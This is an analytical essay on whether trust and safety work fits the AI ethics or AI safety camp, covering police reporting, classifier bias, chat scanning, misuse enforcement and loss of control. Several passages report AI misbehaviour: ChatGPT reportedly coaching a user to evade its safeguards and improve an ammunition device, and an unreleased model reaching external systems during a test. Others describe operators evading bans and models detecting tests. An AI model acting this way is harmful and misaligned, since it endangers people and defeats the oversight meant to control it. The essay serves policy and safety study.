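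Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for requiring companies to disclose more about their decisions rather than to report more users. A duty to report can lead companies to report too much, because courts will punish them for failing to make a necessary report but seldom for making needless ones. A cautious legal department would then send almost everything to the police, who would have to find the few serious cases, much as NCMEC has to sort through child-safety reports that contain little useful information.

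Privacy matters even when a report is correct, because the company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the one it reports. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might call the police. Less than a year later, the public was angry that OpenAI had not called the police. Neither reaction is unreasonable, but a company can't satisfy both.

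Fear of a police visit may also stop people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, and a good reply could direct them to a doctor. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer users to the police automatically when they talked about harming themselves, though the reason it gave was their privacy. The case for holding back is weaker when the user threatens someone else, because that person has no say in the choice. No one knows how many people a reporting duty would silence. Someone actually planning an attack could also switch to an open model on a home computer, where no company can see the conversation.

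A duty to report is easiest to defend when it covers only explicit threats, such as those that name a victim, a date and a weapon. Few people would object to those reports, and few of the reports would be wrong. But such a duty might not have covered Van Rootselaar, and one broad enough to cover her could lead companies to report many harmless people to the police. The Canadian government and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would take some difficult decisions away from a company that has its reputation to consider, although the experts would have the same difficulty telling dangerous users from harmless ones.

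### What each camp would ask

Members of the AI ethics camp would ask who is likely to be harmed by mistaken reports. Police visits are more dangerous for some people than for others, and people with mental illness may be more likely to write things that alarm a reviewer. Members would also want accountability from OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, applied it and kept the decision secret until the Journal found out. These concerns support outside review of referrals, but not all of them favor fewer reports, since the families in Tumbler Ridge are also asking a powerful company to answer for its choices.

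The AI safety camp would look at what the model did. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. If the logs confirm this, a safety researcher would call it a small-scale case of failing to prevent catastrophic misuse, and would want better training and testing. Better refusals might have denied her some practical help, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to call the RCMP.

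Deciding when to report a user to the police is part of enforcement. Someone has to decide how much evidence about a particular person justifies each possible action, knowing that a mistake in either direction can hurt somebody. Besides staying silent or calling the police, the company can ban the user. A ban stops the company from helping the user, but the company also loses its best view of what the user is planning. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she came back without the company noticing. Leaving her account open would have preserved that view but let her keep using the product. Investigators might also look for a parent to contact, or ask an outside expert for an opinion before a ban takes effect.

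Trust and safety professionals make such choices regularly, but they may not have the final say. In the Journal's account, some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Letting the staff who had read the messages decide would have kept the decision away from executives with other interests, but it might not have changed the outcome, because the staff were debating what to do.

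## Whether the outlook fits the AI ethics camp

Like AI ethicists, many trust and safety professionals deal with people whom technology is hurting now. They also draw on social science, law and the experience of people who have suffered abuse, and doubt that better software alone will solve the problem. Trust and safety may therefore be the part of the AI ethics camp that works in company operations, rather than a third constituency.

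Anika Collier Navaroli's career makes this argument look strong. In *The Role of Journalism, Law, and Trust & Safety*, a March 2024 talk published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), she recalled joining the research institute Data & Society in 2015, where she studied facial recognition and predictive policing when it was still controversial to say that AI could be biased. She then worked on platform accountability at the civil rights group Color of Change. Late in 2016 she was at Twitter's headquarters criticising its policies when the head of trust and safety asked how she would fix them. She realised she didn't know, and in 2019 she joined the team.

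One career shows only that people can move between the two groups. The supposed similarities need testing on more people, and even if they are real, the people who share them might not all belong to the same camp.

### Harm to people now

Trust and safety staff and AI ethicists both start from present harm, but they tend to look for its cause in different places. Trust and safety staff usually look first at the user who abuses a product, while AI ethicists look first at the product itself or the institution using it. A fraud investigator, for example, can spend a career on present harm without asking whether the marketplace treats its sellers fairly. Chatbots have narrowed this difference, because the company's own model may write the harmful words.

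Michael Ong, a trust and safety practitioner, warns colleagues about a related blind spot. A team that concentrates on visible, immediate harm may worsen harm that is slower and more diffuse, he writes in *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, a non-profit whose members work in the field. For example, rules against coordinated abuse can end up suppressing legitimate political discussion. AI ethicists routinely study that sort of harm, but Ong evidently thinks his colleagues need reminding of it.

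### Whose knowledge counts

The claim about social science and law holds up fairly well. Of the 47 professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 27 mentioned what they had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science, four law, and four the humanities or media. The other 20 might have different backgrounds, but engineers don't seem to dominate the profession.

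Trust and safety teams use lived experience too, though sometimes in a way that AI ethicists would criticise. For CJR's *Black in Moderation* (2023), Navaroli interviewed six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety at 12 companies between them. None considered themselves an expert on race, but colleagues treated them all as experts on anti-Black hate speech. Several said managers had asked them whether the company should treat the N-word ending in "a" the same as the one ending in "er". When a white colleague called the Confederate flag reclaimed language, one interviewee had to argue that it was a hate symbol.

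Navaroli calls this "Compelled Identity Labor". The company learns what people affected by abuse know, but it does so by making one employee speak for millions, usually without letting that employee make the final decision. Her interviewees still thought it was important to be in the room. Navaroli acknowledges that six people can't represent the whole field. But the AI ethics camp wants affected people to have a say in how systems work, and asking the only Black person on the team is a poor substitute for that.

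### Doubts about technical fixes

In June and July 2022 Blackwell held six online workshops with 33 people who worked on content moderation or studied it. They raised many doubts about automation. One academic said that even on posts rated toxic in one of the biggest datasets, about a third of the labellers disagreed. A data scientist at Twitter said that software performs worst on the hardest cases, so people have to decide the ones with the least clear answers. A participant who moderated an online community described a sexual insult that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Removing it imposes American standards on Australians, but leaving it up exposes other readers to what they see as misogyny.

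Yet people who doubt that software can settle such cases may still want more of it. Kelley and colleagues brought together 43 experts, who expected generative AI to help attackers first and defenders later. The experts hoped to use it to detect harmful content at scale, investigate abuse, answer extremist propaganda and spare moderators some of the worst material. Most of the researchers work at Google, which sells generative AI, but the experts also came from universities and civil society.

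AI ethicists also build technical tools, including tests for bias, but they are more willing than trust and safety professionals to reject a system because of its purpose. Many would worry more about facial recognition if it worked equally well on every face, because the police could then track everyone. A trust and safety team would normally welcome a more accurate classifier.

### Blaming the business

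Blackwell's workshops provide better evidence for a fit when the participants discuss money, because their complaints resemble those of the AI ethics camp. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that anything Facebook introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, which the whole company was trying to raise. She added that performance reviews rewarded new features over the gruelling work of dealing with outsourced moderators. Others blamed venture capital, or companies that moved on to new products before making the old ones safe.

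But some of the participants may already have belonged to the ethics camp. By Blackwell's listing, 18 of the 33 had worked in the technology industry. The other 15 were mostly academics and people from civil society, including Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, a leading research institute in the ethics camp. Blackwell also began with industry staff she already knew. The workshops show that insiders and outside critics can agree about corporate incentives, but they can't show how many insiders agree with the critics.

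Current employees may hold such views but not be free to voice them. Only one of the 16 participants who let Blackwell name them was working for a major technology company at the time, compared with 11 of the 17 who stayed anonymous. Navaroli made her criticisms after leaving. She said in 2024 that companies building language models had "carbon copied" social media's system of self-regulation, which had failed even when it was well funded. She wants Congress to create an independent regulator with powers like those of the board that investigates American plane crashes.

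### From similarity to membership

Even if the similarities were complete, they would not make trust and safety part of AI ethics. The same reasoning would put it in the human rights field, which also tries to protect people online and draws on law and the experience of victims. Hilary Ross and Maia Levy Daniel compare trust and safety with human rights in a 2026 book chapter, and found overlapping goals but different approaches, origins and incentives, according to the abstract in Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Release of New "Trust, Safety, and the Internet We Share"* (2026). They treat the fields as separate, even though they want practitioners in both to work together.

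Both groups have also lost jobs. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut both their AI ethics and their trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. This gives the groups a good reason to ally, but they may still disagree about the purpose of their work.

The disagreement is about power. Ong, who used to work in criminal justice reform, compares trust and safety staff to prosecutors. A prosecutor decides which cases to bring and how hard to press them, and the written law determines much less than outsiders imagine. Ong wants his colleagues to admit that they have similar discretion and to use it carefully. They might ask whether a suspension will do more good than harm, whether they would apply the same rule to everyone in that position, whether the user had a fair hearing, and who is most vulnerable.

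These are good ethical questions, but someone can answer them all without asking why a private company should have such power. Ong mentions the imbalance of power between platforms and users as one of several pressures on the work, but for many in the AI ethics camp it is the main subject. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, describes a split among campaigners. Some still hope to reform the big platforms, while others see a system that surveils and censors people for the benefit of authoritarian leaders and a rich few, and wonder whether it deserves reform.

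Enforcement staff mostly have to take the platform as given, because a person with 500 reports to review has no time to decide whether the service should exist. In a University of Washington study that Jackson cites, one of 20 trust and safety professionals defended the work as a "profit enabler", an argument suited to a chief executive rather than to someone who wants the business broken up.

Trust and safety professionals do sometimes ask whether a product should exist, though. Navaroli lists trying to stop other departments from building certain products among the field's ordinary duties, and Ryan Beiermeister reportedly opposed sexual content in ChatGPT while she ran OpenAI's product policy team. But people in these jobs raise the question about a particular feature and inside the company, which makes the final decision.

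### Whom the practices serve

*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, is the fullest account of how these practices arose. Citron advised technology companies for years, and Waldman studied from outside how such companies turn laws into routines. They write that for decades American technology companies pointed to their moderation practices, and the teams behind them, to resist laws that would have made them answerable for abuse. If so, trust and safety staff who were sincere and did useful work helped their employers avoid the outside accountability that AI ethicists want.

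Citron told part of the story on a podcast that Dean Jackson hosted for Tech Policy Press, *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025). In early 2009 Del Harvey, who was handling abuse at Twitter almost alone, asked her to help explain to the company's leaders what online stalking was and how much it hurt people. Substantial funding came around 2014, after harassment of women in gaming and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs made headlines and advertisers complained. Citron would like to think her arguments persuaded the companies, but she mostly credits market pressure.

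Citron and Waldman think the field is turning from a broad effort to make services healthier into a paperwork exercise. Daphne Keller of Stanford described the same change in Lawfare, writing that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act push companies to make every decision standardised, trackable and open to review. Waldman explained on the podcast how a law's purpose can get lost as a company implements it. A lawyer turns the law into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a plan and an engineer writes code to fit the plan. Each interprets the last person's version, so a duty to reduce harassment might end up as a form that records how many complaints the company closed.

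Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, found this only partly convincing. He argued that Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and Grok praised Hitler because the companies seemed not to care about the consequences, not because they focused too much on compliance. He also thought the article left politics until late, even though public pressure and the threat of regulation had produced many of the field's best results. Waldman agreed that this was fair when Jackson pressed the point on the podcast, citing congressional investigations and years of claims about anti-conservative bias. Jackson is probably right about the recent retreats, but he and the two professors agree that company interests have shaped the work from the start.

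Denyer Willis's *‘Trust and safety’* goes further and argues that the work helps make online capitalism and its inequality seem inevitable. Still, a practice that companies built for their own benefit can attract people with other aims. Jeff Allen, the Integrity Institute's chief research officer, said on Jackson's podcast that staff at Facebook would warn about a problem for a year and then use a burst of bad press to get it fixed. After the company reorganised its civic integrity team in 2021, about half the people on it had to find other kinds of work there. Some of them were frustrated enough to help start the institute.

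When the institute surveyed its members around 2024, 84 percent wanted more regulation of social media. That puts them close to the AI ethics camp on at least one important question. However, people who join a body with this history may be more critical than their colleagues. Allen also cautioned that the members care a great deal about what kind of regulation is adopted.

### The people who do the reviewing

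The two groups' interests conflict most directly over labour. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. The contractor, Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. AI ethicists often cite this case as an example of poor workers being harmed so that richer people can have a polite chatbot. From a trust and safety manager's point of view, the filter protected users, and building it required people to label the examples.

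Managers don't necessarily like the arrangement. Blackwell's participants wanted moderators to get the same pay and benefits as engineers, and criticised targets for average decision time because they encourage mistakes. One recalled a hurricane in the Philippines that cut the power and left the company with no reviewers. But a manager with a fixed budget who doubles moderators' pay can afford only half as many hours of review, and more users will wait for help. An AI ethicist would reply that the company is rich and should raise the budget, and the manager may agree but still have to schedule reviewers within the current one.

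Blackwell argues that salaried trust and safety staff also have too little power to change how platforms work, so they should ally with moderators. Citron and Waldman suggest a union for trust and safety professionals. A single union for both groups would be difficult, because American labour law generally doesn't protect supervisors who want to organise, and many moderators work for contractors abroad. Time reported that in May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT agreed in Nairobi to form their own union. If that union bargained with a platform, some trust and safety managers would be on the platform's side.

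Automation doesn't remove the conflict. Dave Willner expects it to lead to job losses, and people may still have to label disturbing examples to train and test the software.

### A classifier that over-flags a dialect

Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples. Labellers were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

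A company can overlook this kind of error if it measures only overall precision. Suppose a service has a million posts, a tenth of them in the dialect, and 1 percent of the posts in each group are hateful. The classifier catches 80 percent of the hateful posts in both groups, but it also flags 0.4 percent of the innocent posts in the dialect and 0.1 percent of the other innocent posts.

| Posts | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
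|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 800 | 396 | 67% |
| All others | 7,200 | 891 | 89% |
| Total | 8,000 | 1,287 | 86% |

A third of the flags on dialect posts are mistakes, and innocent posts in the dialect are flagged at four times the rate of other innocent posts, although the total looks respectable.

Both groups would call this unjust. A trust and safety team would probably measure precision for each dialect, hire labellers who speak it and retrain the model. Until then, the team might require stronger evidence before flagging a dialect post. Suppose this reduced the wrong flags from 396 to 99 but also lowered the number of hateful posts caught from 800 to 600. It would spare 297 innocent posts and leave up 200 more hateful ones, some of them aimed at other speakers of the dialect. The company would also have to guess which users spoke the dialect, which is uncomfortably close to guessing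 their race.

AI ethicists would support most of these repairs but want the company to go further. They might ask it to publish the error rates, let outsiders audit them and give speakers of the dialect a say in what counts as hate speech. Some would want it to stop removing dialect posts automatically until it had fixed the problem. A trust and safety professional would answer that a pause would also harm people, because reviewers would have to find those 800 hateful posts some other way. The slur that managers asked Navaroli's interviewees about shows why both have a point. The company needs advice from Black speakers, but it should pay them openly for their expertise and give them some authority.

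### Scanning private chats

Suppose a messaging service popular with teenagers is deciding whether to scan private chats for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Both groups agree that grooming is harmful. Many children who are being groomed won't report it, so a scan would find cases the company would otherwise miss.

Many AI ethicists would object that the scan searches millions of people whom nobody suspects. Mistakes would hurt some of them more than others, such as a gay teenager whose hostile parents learn about a harmless conversation. A company that can scan for grooming can also scan for other things. Allen recalled that Turkey's president had threatened to cut off the platforms during an election unless they removed his political opponents, and that X complied. A government that can force a company to remove posts may also be able to force it to search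 messages. The same objection applies to OpenAI's scanning of ChatGPT conversations, which flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Privacy can also be a reason to act. Citron has spent much of her career on stalking and on nude images published without consent, and treats both as violations of intimate privacy. Someone whose stalker is reading her messages has already lost her privacy, whether or not the company reads them too. Citron found Google the hardest company to persuade to act on nonconsensual nude images, because it insisted that it never interfered with search results.

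A trust and safety team that took the objection seriously would look for something narrower than a full scan. The service could stop unknown adults from messaging teenagers, or review a chat only after someone in it complains. It could also investigate adults who contact dozens of children, without reading everyone else's messages. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child abuse images as users uploaded them, then dropped it after privacy groups and security researchers protested. It kept a separate feature that warns children about nude pictures in their messages. The child's device checks the pictures, and Apple doesn't learn the result. This feature protects privacy much better, but it can't lead the police to an offender.

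Trust and safety professionals disagree about how to balance privacy against detecting abuse. In late 2023, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger, which prevents the company from reading them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) objected because Meta would detect less abuse. Many in the field would switch on a narrow, accurate scan and check it regularly for mistakes. An AI ethicist might still refuse, because the staff who promise to keep the scan narrow can't bind the company's next chief executive or a government that wants to use it.

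## Whether the outlook fits the AI safety camp

The argument that trust and safety belongs to the AI safety camp starts from four similarities. Both groups test products before release, prefer several safeguards to one, and expect intelligent opponents to look for a way round every rule. Many members of both groups also work inside AI companies, sometimes on the same model. On this view, trust and safety is applied AI safety, since researchers work out what people could do with a dangerous model and enforcement staff deal with those who try.

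Trust and safety professionals resemble the AI safety camp in planning for opponents. In a talk published by Thorn, a child-safety specialist said that people in trust and safety know that measures won't last if they can't withstand deliberate misuse. Testing before release is newer to the field. Kelley and colleagues describe a field that historically reacted to incidents, for example by removing posts after users complained, and is now moving towards building safety in from the start.

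The two groups also tend to recruit different people. Boucher, a trust and safety practitioner, was struck by an article on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. All the researchers interviewed for it had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most had a PhD or were working on one. Boucher couldn't see how they applied mathematics to safety and thought they were overlooking an established field. Engineers don't seem to dominate trust and safety, judging by what Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had studied.

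People with different training can share a cause, so a better test of fit is whether trust and safety methods work on the dangers that most worry the AI safety camp. The answer differs for misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system, and loss of control, where the system acts against its overseers' intentions.

### Enforcement against misuse

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The current version of Anthropic's similar framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers risk reports and outside review. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written under an earlier version,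 argued that the company had adequate protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

These frameworks reflect the safety camp's fear of catastrophe, but once a model is on sale, much of the protection comes from ordinary enforcement. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how a team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is responsible if it can, bans the accounts, improves the safeguards and shares what it has learned. Anyone who has managed a queue of bullying reports would recognise most of these steps. Identifying those responsible is less familiar from bullying cases, but social platforms had to do it when governments ran fake accounts.

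Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and used what it learned to update its classifiers. According to SC Media, OpenAI may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. It then uses automated and human review to assess how serious the breach was and whether the user has done it before, much as a platform does when choosing between a warning and a ban.

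Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows what an investigation can add to a classifier. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

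Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation, banned its accounts and passed information to others who could act on it. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude. In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to evade European trade controls. Each request for a price quote or a list of suppliers looked ordinary, so a reviewer would have had to see many together to understand what he was doing.

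These methods don't come only from trust and safety. Much of the vocabulary in Anthropic's report comes from computer security and intelligence work, including "kill chain" for the stages of an attack. But the report also covers scams and political influence operations, which trust and safety teams have handled for years, and Anthropic handles these much as it handles weapons. On misuse, then, the argument for a fit mostly succeeds. The work serves the camp's aims, though an investigator can ban a missile engineer without believing that AI might one day escape human control.

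### Where bans fall short

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that people misusing AI may use different models for different parts of an operation.

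A marketplace can tolerate a fraudster who comes back a few days after being banned. Each ban makes the fraudster spend time and money, and the marketplace succeeds if it keeps total losses low. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need a model's help only once, so the safety camp has good reason to want protection that works the first time.

Stricter blocking would also stop some useful work, because the same research may lead to a weapon or a medicine. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's report also describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of molecules from animal venoms and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other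 medicines, but the atlas included molecules that could help someone design a paralysing agent.

The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended. The company concluded that classifiers can't reliably infer a user's intentions in such technical work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust. OpenAI already has a programme of this kind for computer security, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives legitimate experts more capable and permissive models in tiers that depend partly on trust. Ravi Iyer's advice to restrict new accounts on social media follows the same logic, because it lets a company consider who is sending a message when it can't judge the message by its words.

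Such programmes could also help trust and safety staff. Kelley and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids every topic related to children. Such a model stops some offenders but is useless to child-safety experts, who may then use less secure open models instead.

### When nobody is misusing the system

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk separately from evaluating systems and assessing their effects on society. Company frameworks make a similar distinction. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* separates OpenAI's safeguards against misuse from those against misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentator was moderately worried about the framework's thresholds, especially the one for cyber abilities, the only category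 that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

Trust and safety enforcement usually assumes that the opponent is a user. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). There was no customer to warn or ban, and a team watching customers' accounts would have seen no sign of the incident. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well.

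An AI system could also have opportunities that a user lacks. A fraudster has to guess what a marketplace's filter detects, but an AI agent that writes the marketplace's code might be able to read the filter or change it.

Trust and safety teams learn by seeing similar abuse again and again. When bullies invent a new insult, reviewers may have hundreds of examples by the end of the week, and policy staff can rewrite the rule. But a company might not get a second chance after a serious loss of control over an AI system, so the AI safety camp tries to reason about failures nobody has seen yet. This can look like speculation to someone with a queue of reports from real victims.

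The two groups also differ over how much error they can accept. David Sullivan told Frazier and colleagues that trust and safety is "always going to be imperfect, but hopefully improving". That attitude is sensible for moderating billions of posts, but much harder to defend if a single miss could kill millions of people. A company might then reasonably accept thousands of false alarms, or decide not to build the system.

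### What a clean sample can't rule out

The difference shows up in prevalence sampling, the field's standard way of measuring how much harm remains. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no breach. If the true share of breaches is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives about the same answer.

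On a service with a billion conversations, a rate of 0.03 percent would mean 300,000 breaches. A company could be satisfied with that limit for mild insults, but it gives no reassurance about an event that must never happen.

A larger sample helps, but not enough. A million conversations with no breaches found would still be consistent with up to about 3,000 breaches in a billion. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single catastrophic conversation among the billion, reviewers would have to read 950 million of them and be able to recognise it. If reviewers overlooked half the breaches they read, the original sample of 10,000 would be consistent with up to 600,000 breaches instead of 300,000.

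Companies don't rely on random samples alone, because classifiers can check every conversation. But a company needs known examples of a breach to measure how many a classifier misses, and no examples exist of a catastrophe that has never happened. The company can invent some, though a classifier that catches them all may still miss a real case.

The AI safety camp has the same difficulty with its own tests. A model that passes 10,000 randomly varied tests could still fail about 0.03 percent of similar ones, and far more in situations the testers never imagined. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Sampling from real use has an advantage here, because neither the user nor the model can tell which conversations reviewers will read. Judging a model by its behaviour still has limits, which is one reason some safety researchers study its internal workings.

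### Learning from accidents

A defender of trust and safety could reply that loss of control is no longer hypothetical. Accidents with AI agents in 2026 have given companies real cases to investigate. OpenAI responded to its August incident much as a trust and safety team would, by tightening its controls and starting work on a new version of the framework.

Loss of control over AI can take the form of minor incidents as well as a single unforeseeable disaster. A model may reach systems it should not have reached but do little damage, and engineers can examine the logs afterwards. AI companies could learn from such incidents, just as airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes.

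The accidents people notice may be a poor guide to undetected ones. An agent that blunders through a badly secured network leaves obvious traces, but a more capable system trying to avoid detection might not. Engineers can fix the network without learning why the model acted as it did. Outsiders may never hear about an accident inside a laboratory unless the company tells them.

The transfer can also be superficial. In *When AI escapes the sandbox*, Rob Lewington (2026) applies lessons from social media to that year's AI incidents. He heads trust and safety at TP, an outsourcing company that has more than 40,000 people doing this work and would like AI companies to hire it. He advises companies to assess likely harms before they settle on a design, keep records of where their data came from and monitor systems continuously. That would help with two of the problems he mentions, data exposures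 and supposedly private conversations that become searchable online. But despite the "rogue agents" in his subtitle, he doesn't explain how to control a system that works against its overseers.

### What the experts talked about

The workshops that Kelley and colleagues ran give some idea of what trust and safety professionals worry about. The 43 experts met in five groups, one each for child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Each group spent about six hours at a Google office in Dublin, London, San Francisco or Singapore between March 2024 and January 2025.

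The participants described memorable experiences with generative AI and wrote down changes they expected in their own area over the next year or two. They discussed how attackers might use the technology, and then most groups wrote hopeful stories about using it to reduce harm. Participants in all five areas, including a scams expert who said "They get better, we get better", thought that generative AI strengthens both attackers and defenders.

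Some of the experts' worries would be familiar to the AI safety camp. A specialist in violent extremism said people could get around chatbots' safeguards to obtain bomb-making instructions and ideas for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another expert expected AI to make 3D-printed weapons easier to produce, and wrote a story in which an investigator uses AI to break up a terrorist cell that has a bioweapon.

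Loss of control does not appear in the reported findings. The closest example came from an extremism expert, who described chatbots that had encouraged people to carry out attacks because their developers had made them supportive of whatever a user wanted to do. Nobody had intended that result, but the chatbots were agreeing with their users rather than resisting their overseers. An expert on hate and harassment complained that money was going into plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) while present problems went unsolved. This was a complaint about building AGI rather than about the safety camp's research on keeping it under control.

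The experts' silence on loss of control is weak evidence that they dismissed it, because none of the activities asked about it. The discussion of attackers directed attention to people, and the stories had to be optimistic. The researchers also gave each group an introduction to generative AI that covered 15 of its features, including bias, falsehoods, speed and the fact that safety systems can fail, but not the possibility that an AI system might act against its overseers. The last workshop took place more than a year before the August 2026 incident.

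### Five lessons from social media

Antonina Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, makes the most direct case for bringing trust and safety knowledge into AI safety. She worked on trust and safety at TikTok and directed it at Rockstar Games, a video game company, before becoming a research fellow at the French Center for AI Safety. The "techlash" was the public backlash against technology companies around 2018. She thinks that AI companies could avoid another one by learning five lessons:

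- Safety teams need experts on people and society as well as engineers, and those experts should help make decisions.
- Companies should build safety into a product from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well.
- They should disclose failures before someone leaks them.
- They should prepare to detect and respond to harms that nobody foresaw.
- People whom a product might hurt should help design it, and companies should pay them for their expertise.

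Early safety design and openness about failures apply well to loss of control. The safety camp already wants both, and outsiders can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. Vykhrest's history also supports her sense of urgency. Social media companies took years to set up a formal system for sharing information about terrorist content while Islamic State material circulated.

The lessons about expertise and affected people are more useful for some AI risks than for others. A child psychologist can predict how a lonely teenager might respond to a chatbot that claims to love them, but can't tell engineers whether a model is hiding its aims. The public could still have a say in how much risk a company may take, since everyone would be affected if its precautions failed.

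Preparing for unforeseen harm is the hardest lesson to transfer. Vykhrest writes that "Perfection is impossible, but preparedness is achievable", which is true as long as people can still respond after the first failure. She grants that the old methods do not solve everything and that advanced AI raises new technical problems, including how to align it with human intentions, understand its workings and manage systems that act on their own. She also calls for closer links between "adjacent communities", which suggests that she sees trust and safety as close to the AI safety camp but separate from it.

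### Products or models

David Sullivan's view that talk about models distracts from products sounds more like a position of the field's own. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) develops the same idea. In its example, search engines had archived people's conversations with chatbots, a risk that arose from the way two services interacted and that testing the model alone would not have revealed. The same model can also be fairly safe in a spreadsheet but risky in an app that offers children an artificial friend.

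The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* reports that participants at a meeting wanted governance to look beyond individual models to their wider effects. Many, particularly those from the Global South and from front-line work, thought of safety first in terms of harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. The AI ethics camp has similar concerns, so attention to effects beyond the model is not unique to trust and safety.

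The safety camp has good reasons to focus on models anyway. Many products may use the same model, so a fault in it can appear in all of them. A model can also be dangerous before it becomes a product. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The August incident, in which an unreleased model reached outside systems, shows why such a rule might be necessary.

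Ravi Iyer gave another reason in his answer to Sullivan on the podcast. He cited research suggesting that fine-tuning (additional training) meant to remove a dangerous ability may leave it in the model, where someone else can bring it back. He thought dealing with problems earlier was more robust, just as he preferred redesigning social media to removing harmful posts one by one. His point matters most for models that people can download and retrain.

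Sullivan's emphasis is more convincing for misuse. In the venom case, the classifier could not determine the researcher's intent from the text, and Anthropic concluded that it needed information about the user's account and institution, which a company learns by running a service. For loss of control, the safety camp has the better argument, because a model can cause harm during training or testing, before it has users whose accounts a trust and safety team could review.

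## Professional bodies and the field's part in public debate

Trust and safety overlaps with both camps without fully belonging to either, but so do many occupations. To count as a constituency, the field also needs its own institutions and people who will speak for it in public. It has more institutions than outsiders tend to realise, but most of them exist to help people do the work and leave much of the public argument to others.

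### An association that doesn't lobby

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) grew out of a conference on content moderation that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, convened in 2018. According to TSPA's *About Us*, the conference showed that people doing this work needed more of a community. The association now offers them mentoring, a job board, an online chat space and TrustCon, its annual conference.

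TSPA's *Become A Member* defines a practitioner as someone whose daily work involves developing or enforcing rules about acceptable content or behaviour. That covers front-line reviewers, vice-presidents, engineers who automate policies and data scientists who measure prevalence. Students can also join, as can academics and non-profit staff who work on the subject, but salespeople, marketers and government employees can't. An analyst who bans accounts at Anthropic would qualify, but a colleague who studies whether models hide their aims probably wouldn't. The membership rules therefore separate trust and safety from AI safety, much as David Sullivan did when he described the teams inside a company.

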